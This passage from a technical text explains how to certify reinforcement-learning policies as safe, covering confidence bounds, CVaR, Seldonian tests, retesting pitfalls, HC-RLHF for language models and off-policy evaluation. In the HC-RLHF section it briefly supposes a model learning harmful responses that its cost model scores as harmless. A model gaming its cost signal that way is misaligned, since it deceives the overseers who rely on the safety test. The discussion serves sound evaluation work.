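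Vincent, Feldman and Schwager use a third bound, which goes back to the statistician T. W. Anderson. The evaluator computes ε = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ), replaces the costs of the lowest-cost fraction ε of the observed episodes with the maximum cost b, and averages again. The result is never worse than Hoeffding's bound. To bound CVaR, the evaluator makes the same replacement but averages only the worst fraction α of the episodes. If ε is larger than α, the replaced episodes fill that entire fraction and the bound is b. For α = 0.01 and 95% confidence, this happens whenever n is below 14,979.

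They tested their bounds on simulated running and swimming robots, computing each bound 1,000 times with δ = 0.2 and a fresh batch of 100 episodes each time. For all four measures, at least 80% of the bounds were above the true value, as the theory requires. In their experience, the quantile bound tends to be tighter than the bounds on expected cost and CVaR.

### The least that a valid bound can be

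Some of this looseness comes from the methods, but some of it is unavoidable. To find the unavoidable part, suppose that a policy costs b with a small probability q and nothing otherwise. Its expected cost is qb. By the same arithmetic as for failure-free episodes, its chance of getting through n episodes without any cost is above δ whenever q is below 1 − δ^(1/n). For every such q, a valid upper bound has to be at least qb after n free episodes, or it would be wrong for this policy more often than δ allows. So after n episodes with zero cost

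upper bound on expected cost ≥ b · (1 − δ^(1/n))

Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, give the example of a fair coin scored 0 or 1, which produces four zeros in a row with probability 6.25%. Since this is more than 5%, no valid 95% upper bound on the mean can be below 0.5 after four zeros.

For CVaR, the costly episodes all belong to the worst fraction α, as long as q is below α. They make up a share q/α of it, so the average over that fraction is qb/α and

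upper bound on CVaR ≥ b · (1 − δ^(1/n)) / α

If b = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and none of n = 10,000 episodes causes any damage, the bound on the expected cost must be at least 0.30. For α = 0.01, the bound on CVaR must be at least 30, so the evaluation cannot show that the policy's worst 1% of episodes cost less than 30 on average. With fewer than 299 episodes, the worst 1% could all cost 1,000, so the bound on CVaR has to be 1,000.

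These limits are attainable. The evaluator counts the episodes with any cost and uses the binomial calculation to get an upper bound U on the probability of such an episode. No episode can cost more than b, so the expected cost is at most bU and CVaR is at most bU/α. If no test episode had a cost, U is 1 − δ^(1/n) and both bounds equal their limits. The next table shows how many zero-cost episodes this method needs to support each claim at 95% confidence when b = 1,000, and compares it with the more general bounds.

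| Claim | Binomial method | General method |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of episodes cost more than 25 | 299 | 14,979 (Hoeffding) |
| Expected cost is at most 25 | 119 | 2,397 (Hoeffding), 346 (empirical Bernstein) |
| CVaR over the worst 1% is at most 25 | 11,982 | about 24 million (Anderson) |

The expected-cost claim requires the fewest episodes because it is the least strict. A policy can cost 1,000 in 2.5% of episodes and still meet it, but that policy would violate the 1% exceedance claim. If b rises to 10,000, the expected-cost claim requires 1,197 episodes instead of 119, while the exceedance claim still requires 299.

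This shortcut works only when costs are rare. If the robot brushes a hazard in most episodes, U is close to 1 and the bound is close to b. The evaluator can then choose a threshold t before the test and bound the probability U of exceeding t instead. Costs up to t count as t and costs above it count as b, which gives

expected cost ≤ t + (b − t)U and CVaR ≤ t + (b − t)U/α

where U/α counts as 1 if it is larger. The bound cannot be below t, so it is mainly useful for limiting the tail.

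Learned-Miller and Thomas propose a bound that would serve both purposes. It works for any costs with a known maximum, equals the limit above when every episode has zero cost, and was about as tight as the Student's t interval in their simulations. They proved its coverage only for outcomes with two possible values, one of which is the maximum, and conjectured that it holds for other outcomes. An evaluator could use the bound to compare candidate policies, but a safety certificate based on it would depend on the conjecture.

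### Costs without a maximum

If the cost of an episode has no limit, the same construction rules out any upper bound on the average cost. Any policy can be changed slightly so that an episode has probability q of ending in a disaster with cost b. If q is far below 1/n, an evaluator who runs n episodes will almost certainly see no disaster, and the record will look like that of the original policy. But b can be arbitrarily large, so the expected cost can be too. With n = 10,000 and q = one in ten million, 99.9% of evaluations miss the disaster, yet a disaster with a cost of one trillion raises the expected cost by 100,000.

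A valid bound has to allow for this changed policy however large b is. A 95% upper bound would therefore have to be infinite in at least 95% of evaluations, even for a policy that never does damage. Bahadur and Savage (1956) established impossibility results of this kind in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. Chen (2023) works through the case relevant here, an upper bound on the mean of a quantity that cannot be negative, in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. The result also covers CVaR, because CVaR is at least as large as the mean.

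Newer methods still need a maximum cost. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) derives several bounds on CVaR, and its upper bounds assume this maximum is known. Some authors instead make an assumption about the tail of the cost distribution, for example that large costs are no more common than under a normal distribution. Such an assumption may be reasonable if it comes from physics, but the test episodes cannot confirm it, because a disaster that occurs in none of them could still make it false.

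Another remedy is to cap the cost, so that everything above 1,000 counts as 1,000. The bound is then correct for the capped cost. That is enough for an insurer who pays at most 1,000 per accident, but whoever pays the rest has no guarantee. Exceedance probabilities and quantiles need no maximum cost, because the disaster adds only q to the exceedance probability, however large its cost. However, they don't limit how bad the worst episodes can be.

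### The same policies under different measures

Santhosh and colleagues applied several of these measures to the same policies in *CORE-RL*. They used three Safety-Gymnasium tasks: the Goal task with a simple robot, the Goal task with a car-like robot, and a task in which a four-legged robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. They trained policies with PPO and TRPO, standard algorithms that maximise reward and ignore cost, and with the Lagrangian versions, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, using a cost limit of 25. They ran each algorithm once per task, so the results describe twelve individual policies and are weak evidence about the algorithms in general.

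Each policy ran 10,000 episodes per noise setting, with d = 100, a 5% tolerance and 90% confidence across all nine settings of a noise type. The binomial bound applied to failures, and Hoeffding's inequality applied to average reward and cost.

For one PPO policy, the bound on failure probability was tight, but the bound on average reward was very loose. The policy was tested in the Goal task with the simple robot and small random disturbances to its actions (noise level 0.05). It failed in 10.9% of episodes, and the upper bound on its failure probability was 11.6%. Its average reward was 26.45, and the lower bound on that average was −273.54.

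The assumed range of rewards explains the second result. Dividing δ = 0.10 among nine settings gives ln(1/δ) = ln 90, or 4.5, and √(4.5 / 20,000) is 0.015. The margin was 300, so the assumed range must have been 300/0.015 = 20,000. The margin is also 300 for the four-legged robot, but the TRPO-Lagrangian policy earned 2,863 on average, so the lower bound of 2,563 is still informative. In the Goal task without observation noise, average rewards were between about 11 and 27, so a margin of 300 is too large to distinguish the policies.

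Running more episodes would hardly help, since a margin of 1 would take about 900 million. The empirical Bernstein bound would not solve the problem either. With a range of 20,000, its last term is 24 after 10,000 episodes, so the lower bound could be at most 2. Using a range that fits the task is more efficient. If the evaluator could show from the reward function that every episode's reward lies within a range of 100, Hoeffding's margin would be 1.5 with the same data.

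The TRPO-Lagrangian policies resemble the two delivery robots. Their average costs without noise are almost the same on all three tasks, but their chances of exceeding the budget differ.

| Task | Average cost | Upper bound on expected cost | Episodes over d = 100 | Upper bound on exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 29.7 | 44.7 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Goal, simple robot | 29.3 | 44.3 | 2.1% | 2.4% |
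| Goal, car-like robot | 28.9 | 43.9 | 3.0% | 3.4% |

The car-like robot would rank slightly ahead on expected cost alone, although it exceeds the budget most often. All three would exceed a budget of 25 on expected cost but pass a 5% limit on the probability of a cost above 100.

Santhosh and colleagues do not report CVaR, but the threshold method gives a bound on it from their counts. With t = 100, b = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the average cost over the worst 5% of episodes is at most 108 for the four-legged robot. The bound is 539 for the simple robot in the Goal task and 714 for the car-like robot. With the same number of episodes and the same confidence, the Anderson bound could not have been below 300 for any of them. These are upper limits, so the true averages may be much closer together, but the data rule out an average above 108 only for the four-legged robot.

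### The budget d

The choice of d can by itself determine whether a policy is judged safe. Santhosh and colleagues repeated their calculation for the TRPO-Lagrangian policies with budgets from 25 to 1,500. The table gives the upper bound on the failure probability, averaged over nine settings with small, bounded disturbances to observations and actions. Here an episode also counts as a failure if the robot does not complete its task.

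| Task | d = 25 | d = 50 | d = 100 | d = 250 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 79.5% | 37.6% | 3.2% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Goal, simple robot | 47.5% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Goal, car-like robot | 46.4% | 22.0% | 5.2% | 2.3% | 1.9% |

By these averages, with a tolerance of 5%, no policy passes at d = 50, two pass at d = 100 and all three pass at d = 250. The bounds are very high at d = 25, even though that was the limit during training, because a policy trained to keep its average near 25 can easily exceed 25 in half of its episodes. At d = 1,000 the budget no longer matters because no episode can exceed it, so the remaining failures are all uncompleted tasks.

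An average over nine settings also hides differences between them. The car-like robot fails at d = 100 on average but passes in two settings, with bounds of 4.92% and 4.99%. If a deployed robot could face any of the nine settings, the relevant bound is the largest one.

If a vendor can choose the budget d after the test, almost any policy can pass. The evaluator should set d before the test, based on how much harm the operator can accept. When nobody can justify a particular budget, reporting the quantile is more honest, because readers of the certificate can then compare it with the budget they consider acceptable.

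### Episodes that end early

Total cost grows with time, so a policy can look safer because its episodes are shorter. For example, a robot that falls over in the first second cannot exceed a speed limit for the rest of the episode.

The four-legged robot with the PPO-Lagrangian policy shows the effect clearly. Santhosh and colleagues added increasing random noise to its actions and recorded budget violations and task failures, counting episodes that ended early as task failures.

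| Action noise | Budget exceeded | Task failed | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 1.6% | 80.9% |
| 0.05 | 47.4% | 25.5% | 68.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.05% | 76.7% | 76.8% |

Under strong noise, the robot largely stops completing its task, yet one of the worst policies in the evaluation would then easily pass if judged by the safety column alone. Expected cost can mislead in the same way. With action noise of 0.10, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy's average cost on this robot fell from 29.7 to 18.6, while its task failure rate rose from 0.8% to 36%.

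This is why Santhosh and colleagues also count an uncompleted task as a failure. This choice changes verdicts even without noise. In the Goal task, the PPO-Lagrangian policy for the car-like robot exceeded the budget in 3.7% of episodes and failed the task in 10.1%. It would pass on safety alone, but its combined failure rate is 13.7%. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy for the same robot narrowly missed the combined certificate but would pass separate tests, with upper bounds of 3.4% for safety failures and 1.9% for task failures.

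The combined definition treats a robot that stops in a safe place the same as one that drives through hazards, so an operator who cares mostly about injuries may reject a cautious policy that would have suited them. Reporting the two separate rates alongside the combined one solves most of this problem. If ending early is itself dangerous, as when a walking robot falls on someone, the evaluator can instead assign the maximum cost to the steps the episode did not complete. Both the combined definition and this rule remove the advantage of failing early.

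### Harms that the episodes do not measure

Even a correct bound does not cover harms that the cost signal omits. The PPO policy for the car-like robot completed its task in all 10,000 episodes without noise. If the evaluator had recorded only task completion, the upper bound on the failure probability would have been 0.04%. But the robot exceeded its hazard budget, as measured by the cost signal, in 19.5% of the same episodes.

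Running a million episodes would have lowered the first number further but brought the evaluator no closer to the second. A more cautious measure would not help either, because the CVaR of a cost that is always recorded as zero is zero. Santhosh and colleagues address this by having the client define the task and the costs, since a vendor may have trained on a reward that leaves out some of the client's requirements. The evaluation can then catch what the vendor left out, but it still misses any requirement the client forgets to include.

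A time limit leaves out harms in a similar way. Suppose that each test episode lasts 1,000 steps and that the robot's motor overheats after 5,000. Then even 10,000 episodes, or ten million steps of driving, give no information about overheating. Kueffner and colleagues illustrate the general problem with repeated coin tosses. Heads will eventually come up if it has any chance at all, but no finite run of tails can distinguish a small chance of heads from no chance. Without further assumptions, there is therefore no guarantee about what happens in the long run.

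Extending the result beyond the time limit requires an assumption about how the system changes. If every stretch of 1,000 steps began in the same conditions as a test episode, and the failure probability of one stretch were at most 0.0003, then the probability of a failure in ten stretches would be at most 0.003. But a robot that heats up, wears down or drains its battery does not begin its tenth stretch in the same conditions as its first. The direct solution is to run test episodes for as long as the robot will work between resets. With a fixed amount of testing time, this means fewer episodes and a weaker bound on p, but p is then the probability of a failure at any point between resets.

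Discounting can make the time limit matter little, but only because it gives late harm almost no weight. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, everything after step 1,000 adds less than 0.005 to the expected discounted cost, so an evaluator can stop there and still have an almost exact bound. Under the same discounting, even a crash at step 1,000 with a cost of 1,000 would add only about 0.04.

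## Keeping the safety test valid when policies are selected, retrained and retested

The bounds so far apply to a policy that the developer fixed before running the test episodes. But developers usually train many versions, keep the one that looks safest, and test it. If it fails, they retrain it and test again. Each of these habits gives an unacceptable policy extra chances to pass by luck.

### Selecting on one set of episodes and testing on another

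Suppose a developer has 50 versions of the robot's policy and wants one that fails in at most 5% of episodes. They run each version for 59 episodes, find one with no failures, and report the usual 95% upper bound of 4.95% on its failure probability. If all 50 versions have failure probabilities just above 5%, each has a nearly 5% chance of completing its 59 episodes without a failure. The chance that at least one does so, leading the developer to certify a version that fails too often, is about 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

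The bound is wrong because the developer picked the version for its lucky record. If the same version ran another 59 episodes, it would have less than a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure. Thomas and colleagues show that if an algorithm uses the same data to compute a bound for every policy and then picks from those that look safe, its error rate can be as high as min{1, δ|Θ|}, where δ is the error rate allowed for each bound and |Θ| is the number of policies it can choose from. With δ = 0.05, this limit reaches 1 at 20 policies, and a search over the weights of a neural network has far more to choose from.

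The harm from selection depends on how often the candidates fail. If all 50 versions failed in 10% of episodes, the chance of a false certificate would be about 10% instead of 92%. But training against a safety limit tends to produce policies close to that limit, where false certificates are more likely.

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it returns an unacceptable policy with probability at most δ. Their design works as follows:

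1. Divide the data into a selection set and a test set.
2. Use the selection set to choose one candidate policy.
3. Compute a 1 − δ confidence bound for the candidate from the test set alone.
4. Return the candidate if the bound meets the threshold, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The test set had no influence on which policy became the candidate, so the bound is as valid as it would be for a policy fixed in advance. This is true for any search method in step 2, although a bad search produces candidates that fail the test.

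A search that doesn't account for the coming test will often produce such candidates, because the policy with the highest reward among those that seem safe tends to only just seem safe. The algorithm therefore uses the selection set to make a pessimistic prediction of the bound that the test will give. One general-purpose version in the paper does this by doubling the margin of the t-test.

"No Solution Found" can mean that no acceptable policy exists or that there are too few data to identify one. Thomas and colleagues consider their design most useful where an existing policy, such as a patient's current insulin treatment, can stay in place after this result. They also note that an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" is Seldonian. Judging an algorithm therefore requires knowing how often it returns a policy, as well as its error rate.

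### How to divide the episodes

Using more episodes for selection makes it easier to find a good candidate, but leaves fewer for the test and so loosens the bound. Suppose the developer has 1,000 episodes in total and divides those used for selection equally among ten candidates. The table shows the lowest 95% bound that the test could give, and the chance that a bad candidate, with p = 0.05, has no failures during selection.

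| Test episodes | Bound if none fails | Selection episodes per candidate | Bad candidate looks clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.37% | 20 | 36% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 50 | 7.7% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 70 | 2.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 80 | 1.7% |

A test of 800 episodes is large enough to prove a low failure probability, but it may leave too few episodes for the developer to select a candidate that has one. If the developer tests on only 200, they will probably choose well but cannot certify a tolerance of 1%, even if the policy never fails in the test. Thomas and colleagues use 20% of the data for selection and 80% for the test in their regression algorithms. No single ratio suits every problem, so it seems better to set the size of the test from the tolerance and the number of failures to allow, and use the remaining episodes for selection. If a simulator can easily produce new episodes, the developer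 can use as many as they like for selection and then run a fresh test.

### Several tests at once

With Bonferroni's correction, an evaluator can test many policies or conditions without a separate selection set by using δ/m in place of δ for each of the m tests. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual chances, so it stays at or below δ. This is true even if the tests share episodes or layouts, as long as the policies and conditions do not depend on the test data.

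If an evaluator tests a robot in nine configurations and wants 90% confidence that all nine bounds are correct, each bound has δ = 0.10/9 ≈ 0.011 instead of 0.10. For a tolerance of 5%, this raises the number of failure-free episodes needed from 45 to 88 per configuration, or from 405 to 792 in total.

The evaluator does not need the correction if the robot will be accepted only when it passes in all nine configurations. A robot that is unacceptable in even one configuration would have to pass that configuration's test by luck, which happens at most 10% of the time with 45 episodes. The evaluator does need the correction when reporting which configurations are safe, because wrongly passing any one of the nine would make the report false.

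If a developer tests 50 versions of a policy and will accept any version that passes, the test must be corrected for the number of versions. With a 1% tolerated failure rate and 95% joint confidence, each version needs 688 failure-free episodes instead of 299, or 34,400 in total. If the developer selects a version using separate data, only that version needs 299 failure-free test episodes, in addition to the episodes used for selection. Using separate data usually requires fewer episodes overall when there are many candidates.

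In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) look for a way to avoid both problems. They study decisions such as which app users should receive text messages, where a new policy should improve one outcome without making others worse. The effects are small compared with the noise, so a policy that looks good on the selection data often fails on the test data. Correcting the bounds for every candidate policy makes them too loose to be useful.

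Cho and colleagues' method uses all the data both to select a policy and to test it, but limits how much any single observation can influence the selection. This property, called algorithmic stability, comes from research on privacy. If the selection depends only weakly on the data, a small correction to the bounds is enough to keep the test valid. On real data about text messages, Cho and colleagues report that the method detected acceptable policies up to 300% more often than alternatives with the same guarantee. However, it chooses from a finite list of policies and assumes that one decision doesn't affect the circumstances of the next. A robot's earlier moves determine where it is, so the method can't be applied directly to the robot's individual steps.

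### Retraining after a failed test

A developer whose policy fails the test will usually retrain it and try again. If every version is just above the tolerance and each faces a fresh test with δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, even though the error rate of each test is still 5%. The same happens if the developer repeats the test on an unchanged policy.

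Bonferroni's correction requires knowing the number of tests in advance, which a developer rarely does. The evaluator can instead give each attempt a share of δ so that the shares total at most δ, however many attempts there are. One schedule gives attempt i an error rate of 6δ/(π²i²). For a tolerance of 1% and δ = 0.05, the first attempt then needs 348 clean episodes instead of 299, and the tenth needs 806. The requirement keeps growing with each attempt, but the chance that the project ever obtains a false certificate stays below 5%.

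If developers can study the failures before retesting on the same 299 layouts, they can train the robot to handle those layouts and little else. Using fresh layouts for each attempt prevents this. If that takes too many resources, the evaluator can reveal only that the policy failed. The next version then cannot depend on which layouts the policy failed on, so the schedule still works.

An evaluator can only correct for the tests they know about. If a developer privately tests ten versions of a policy and submits the one with the best results, the chance that an unsafe policy passes can be up to ten times the stated error rate. This is a good reason for the evaluator to run the final episodes, or at least to require a record of every test, including the failed ones.

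### Stopping when the bound looks good

Extending a test has a similar effect to repeating it. The evaluator who extended a 299-episode test to 473 episodes after one failure accepted a policy with p = 0.01 in 7.6% of cases. Two further extensions, to 628 and 773 episodes, raise this to 10.7%.

Without a limit on the number of episodes, the error rate goes to 100%. Kueffner and colleagues derive this from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far an average strays from its true value over an endless series of observations. A fixed-sample interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the average repeatedly strays slightly further than that, so the interval will at some point exclude the true value if the evaluator continues long enough.

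A confidence sequence solves this problem. For an upper bound U_n after n episodes, the two guarantees are

fixed sample: for each n, Pr( p ≤ U_n ) ≥ 1 − δ

confidence sequence: Pr( p ≤ U_n for all n ) ≥ 1 − δ

In the confidence sequence, a single error probability δ covers every number of episodes n at once, so the evaluator can check the results after each episode and stop for any reason.

An evaluator can get such a guarantee by keeping a running score M, which starts at 1. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and the evaluator guesses that a good policy has p = 0.001. After each episode, they multiply M by the probability of the outcome if p = 0.001, divided by its probability if p = 0.01. A success multiplies M by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and a failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. If the true p is 0.01 or more, M does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it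 ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the evaluator accepts the policy as soon as M reaches 20.

| Failures so far | Fixed-sample plan | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |

This test, which allows stopping at any time, needs 33 more episodes than the fixed test of 299 if none fails. However, a policy with p = 0.001 will eventually pass it, after about 445 episodes on average, whereas the same policy fails the fixed test 26% of the time. If the guess of p is wrong, the error rate is still at most 5%, but good policies may not pass. For example, a policy with p = 0.005 has only about a 51% chance of ever passing.

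Kueffner and colleagues replace the fixed guess with a prediction that changes as data arrive, which gives an interval for p instead of testing p against one tolerance. If the prediction starts from a uniform prior, the upper bound falls to 1% after 984 clean episodes, more than three times the fixed-sample number. The width of a fixed-sample interval is proportional to √( log(1/δ) / n ). The best confidence sequences add a log log n term to log(1/δ) inside the root. This term grows from about 2.2 at 10,000 episodes to only 2.6 at a million.

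They study online statistical model checking, in which a program samples a system with unknown transition probabilities, bounds the probability of reaching some goal, and keeps sampling until the bounds are close enough. They found that most earlier methods used the whole error probability δ at every check, which invalidates the methods' correctness proofs. They name only one sound predecessor, from 2019, and because of a bug, its published code also failed to divide δ properly among the checks.

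They compared 20 methods on a set of standard models, repeated each run ten times, and scored each method by how many times more samples it needed than the best one for that model. Their best method had an average score of 1.3, and their corrected version of the 2019 method had 50. Their claim of needing 50 times fewer samples on average is based on these scores. Confidence sequences account for only part of this improvement, since the best version of the older approach, which still worked in separate rounds but used better intervals and a better schedule for δ, scored 5.9. Much of the gain also comes from deciding where in the model to sample next, so an evaluator who counts the failures of one fixed policy should not expect a fifty-fold reduction in samples.

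A 2026 article by Bongers in *ERCIM News* applies the same idea to data logged under another policy. In a small grid game, ordinary intervals were increasingly likely to have missed the true value at least once as data accumulated, while the confidence sequence stayed within its error rate. These sequences are asymptotic, so their guarantee is only approximate for small samples, and the underlying paper is still in progress.

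### A Seldonian test for language models

Reinforcement learning is now used most prominently to train language models, where the policy is the model and an episode can be as short as one prompt and one response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores become the reward. Safe RLHF learns two such scores, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harmfulness. It trains the policy to maximise the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit, but does not test whether the trained policy meets that limit.

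Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add the Seldonian test in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains a candidate on the rest under a stricter cost limit, to make it likely to pass. The candidate then answers the reserved prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average score. If the bound is above the threshold, the method returns "No Solution Found". The confidence level is approximate because it relies on a t-test, and the guarantee also assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

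The main check of the guarantee consisted of 30 runs of the whole method with δ = 0.1 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with 1,000 training prompts resampled for each run. No run returned a model whose average cost was above the threshold on a large separate dataset. Thirty runs without an error give a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the error rate, which is just enough to support the promised 10% if resamples of the same data are treated as independent. But all 30 candidates were acceptable and passed the safety test, so the experiment shows that the training produced good candidates, not that the test would stop a bad one.

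A second experiment used a model with 3 billion parameters, 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 test prompts. HC-RLHF met all five thresholds tested, from 0 down to −12, and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The experiment had one run per threshold, and Chittepu and colleagues say that one trial is not enough to establish a failure rate.

The bound applies to the cost model's scores, which are not the same as harm. A bound on the average also allows a minority of very harmful responses. The zero point is arbitrary too, because the cost model learns only from differences between two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score would fit the human judgements equally well but could turn a pass into a failure. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that raise the scores of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones, but HC-RLHF omits them.

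The reserved prompts are new to the candidate, but the cost model that scores its answers is the same one used to train it. If the candidate has learned to write harmful responses that this cost model scores as harmless, those responses will also score well in the test. Results from a separate judge give some reassurance. On 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4 rated the HC-RLHF model's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. A certificate about harm itself would require people or an independent model to judge the test responses, and their errors would limit what the certificate could guarantee.

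### Conformal Policy Control and average risk

A safety test gives a yes or no answer about one candidate. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead adjust how far a new policy may depart from an old one. They assume a safe policy π₀, whose expected loss is at most a chosen level α, and an optimised policy π of unknown safety. The deployed policy chooses action a in situation x with a probability proportional to

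min( π(a|x), β · π₀(a|x) )

As β increases, the policy shifts from behaving like the safe policy to behaving like the optimised one. To set β, the method estimates the loss at each value by reweighting the losses recorded under earlier policies, starting with the safe one, and adds an allowance for the worst possible next loss. It increases β from a small value until the estimate exceeds α. The theorem covers this choice of policy, so the method doesn't need a separate selection set.

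For losses between 0 and B, the guarantee is

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · s

where s measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one observation in the calibration data were replaced by another. This expectation is an average over the new episode and also over the calibration data. A Seldonian guarantee limits how often the procedure returns a policy whose own expected loss is too high.

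With α = 0.05 and s near zero, suppose that 90% of calibrations lead to a policy that never fails and 10% lead to one that fails half the time. The average failure rate is 5%, so the conformal guarantee holds, even though one calibration in ten produces a policy that fails at ten times the limit. A Seldonian algorithm with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05 could not produce such a bad policy that often. However, it could return a policy that always fails in 5% of runs and one that fails 5% of the time in the rest, which gives an average failure rate of 9.75%. So neither guarantee implies the other. A company that calibrates thousands of separate systems may care mostly about the average, but someone who has to approve one particular robot needs the Seldonian guarantee.

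The guarantee on the average often requires less caution than a high-probability guarantee. Prinster and colleagues first tested their calibration rule on a language model's answers to medical questions, where it filtered out doubtful claims to limit the share of false ones. Over 25 random splits of the data, the rule kept this share at or below the target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives. One alternative, Learn Then Test, had to discard more true claims to give its high-probability guarantee.

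Two other experiments tested the control of policies. In one, a program chose which data points to learn from in three datasets where some points were forbidden. The method kept violations at the 20% target, and prediction errors still fell. In the other, a small language model proposed sequences in an artificial version of protein design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules. Capping that share at levels above 60% slightly improved the best results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

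Those limits are far looser than a safety certificate would normally allow, and the constraints were synthetic. The theorem assumes exact weights, but finding them requires too much computation, so the working algorithm approximates them. Someone must also know beforehand that the safe policy meets α, and if that knowledge comes from test episodes, it needs its own certificate.

### One policy, not the algorithm that produced it

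A passed test covers only the policy that ran in the test episodes. Thomas and colleagues distinguish the probability that a given policy misbehaves from the probability that an algorithm returns a policy that is likely to misbehave. A Seldonian guarantee limits the second probability, but only when the whole procedure is run, including the test. If a developer retrains with the same code and skips the test, the earlier pass gives no guarantee about the new policy.

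Retraining can produce quite a different policy even if the code and settings are identical. Training begins with random network weights and continues with random exploration, both of which depend on a number called the seed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that researchers commonly compared algorithms on only a few training runs per task and ignored the resulting uncertainty. On a benchmark of Atari games, conclusions based on average scores alone differed substantially from those of a proper statistical analysis. They studied performance rather than safety, but a policy's failure probability depends on the same random training process.

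Researchers still sometimes train each algorithm only once per task, as Santhosh and colleagues did. They ran 10,000 episodes per noise setting, but more episodes would not have helped support a claim about the algorithm, because each training run counts as one observation for such a claim.

Such a claim is possible, but it takes many training runs. To show with 95% confidence that at most 10% of runs produce an unacceptable policy, a developer would need 29 runs in a row to produce acceptable ones, if they could recognise an acceptable policy with certainty. If they rely on a test that accepts an unacceptable policy up to 5% of the time, they need 31 runs, and all 31 policies have to pass. At 299 episodes per test, that takes 9,269 episodes.

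It is usually simpler to test the policy that will be used. Any later update then requires a new test with its own share of δ, even if the developer considers the change harmless or it leaves the network's weights alone. For example, many policies sample actions from learned probabilities, and developers often switch this randomness off for evaluation. If the robot took its most probable action in every test episode but samples its actions in use, the certificate does not apply to the policy in use.

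## Certifying a policy from data logged under another policy

Every test so far has required running the new policy, which is hard to justify when a bad policy could hurt someone. A hospital that wants to know whether a new insulin policy fails in more than 1% of cases cannot simply try it on 299 patients, but it has records of patients treated under its current policy. Off-policy evaluation uses records like these, collected under a logging policy b, to estimate how a different policy π would perform.

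### Reweighting logged episodes

The logged episodes show what can happen, but in the wrong proportions, because π would choose some actions more often than b did and others less often. An importance weight corrects for this. The probability of an episode is the probability of its starting state, times the probability of each action, times the probability of each next state. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy. If the evaluator divides the episode's probability under π by its probability under b, everything else cancels:

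W = π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/b(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/b(a_T|s_T)

The evaluator therefore needs both policies' action probabilities but no model of the surroundings. Multiplying an episode's return R (its total reward) by W gives the importance-weighted return. Its average over logged episodes is correct for the new policy:

E_b[W·R] = Σ Pr_b(τ) · (Pr_π(τ)/Pr_b(τ)) · R(τ) = Σ Pr_π(τ) · R(τ) = E_π[R]

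where the sums run over all possible episodes τ. The same holds for failures. If F is 1 for a failed episode and 0 otherwise, the average of W·F is the new policy's failure probability p.

Suppose a robot chooses between going forward and turning at each step. The logging policy picks each action with probability 0.5, and the new policy goes forward with probability 0.9. Each forward step multiplies the episode's weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each turn multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. An episode with two forward steps and one turn has a weight of 1.8 × 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.648, so a failure in it counts as 0.648 of a failure. Over 20 steps, the weights can become very large or very close to zero.

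| Forward steps out of 20 | Weight | Share of logged episodes | Share of the new policy's episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00004 | 17.6% | 0.0006% |
| 14 | 0.24 | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| 16 | 19 | 0.46% | 9.0% |
| 18 | 1,574 | 0.018% | 28.5% |
| 20 | 127,482 | 0.0001% | 12.2% |

The new policy goes forward at least 18 times in 68% of its episodes, but only about one logged episode in 5,000 does. Most logged episodes therefore barely affect the average, which depends mainly on a few.

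A common rule of thumb divides the number of logged episodes by the average squared weight to get an effective sample size. Each step multiplies that average by (1.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 1.64, so over 20 steps it reaches 1.64²⁰, or about 19,800. 10,000 logged episodes are then equivalent to about half an episode of running the new policy. In practice, people estimate the effective sample size from the log, as (ΣW)²/ΣW². *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) reports a milder case, with single decisions instead of long episodes, where 10,000 logged samples had an effective sample size of 655. The estimate from the log can be too high, since it is never below 1. It also understates how much the two policies differ if the log happens to contain none of the episodes with huge weights.

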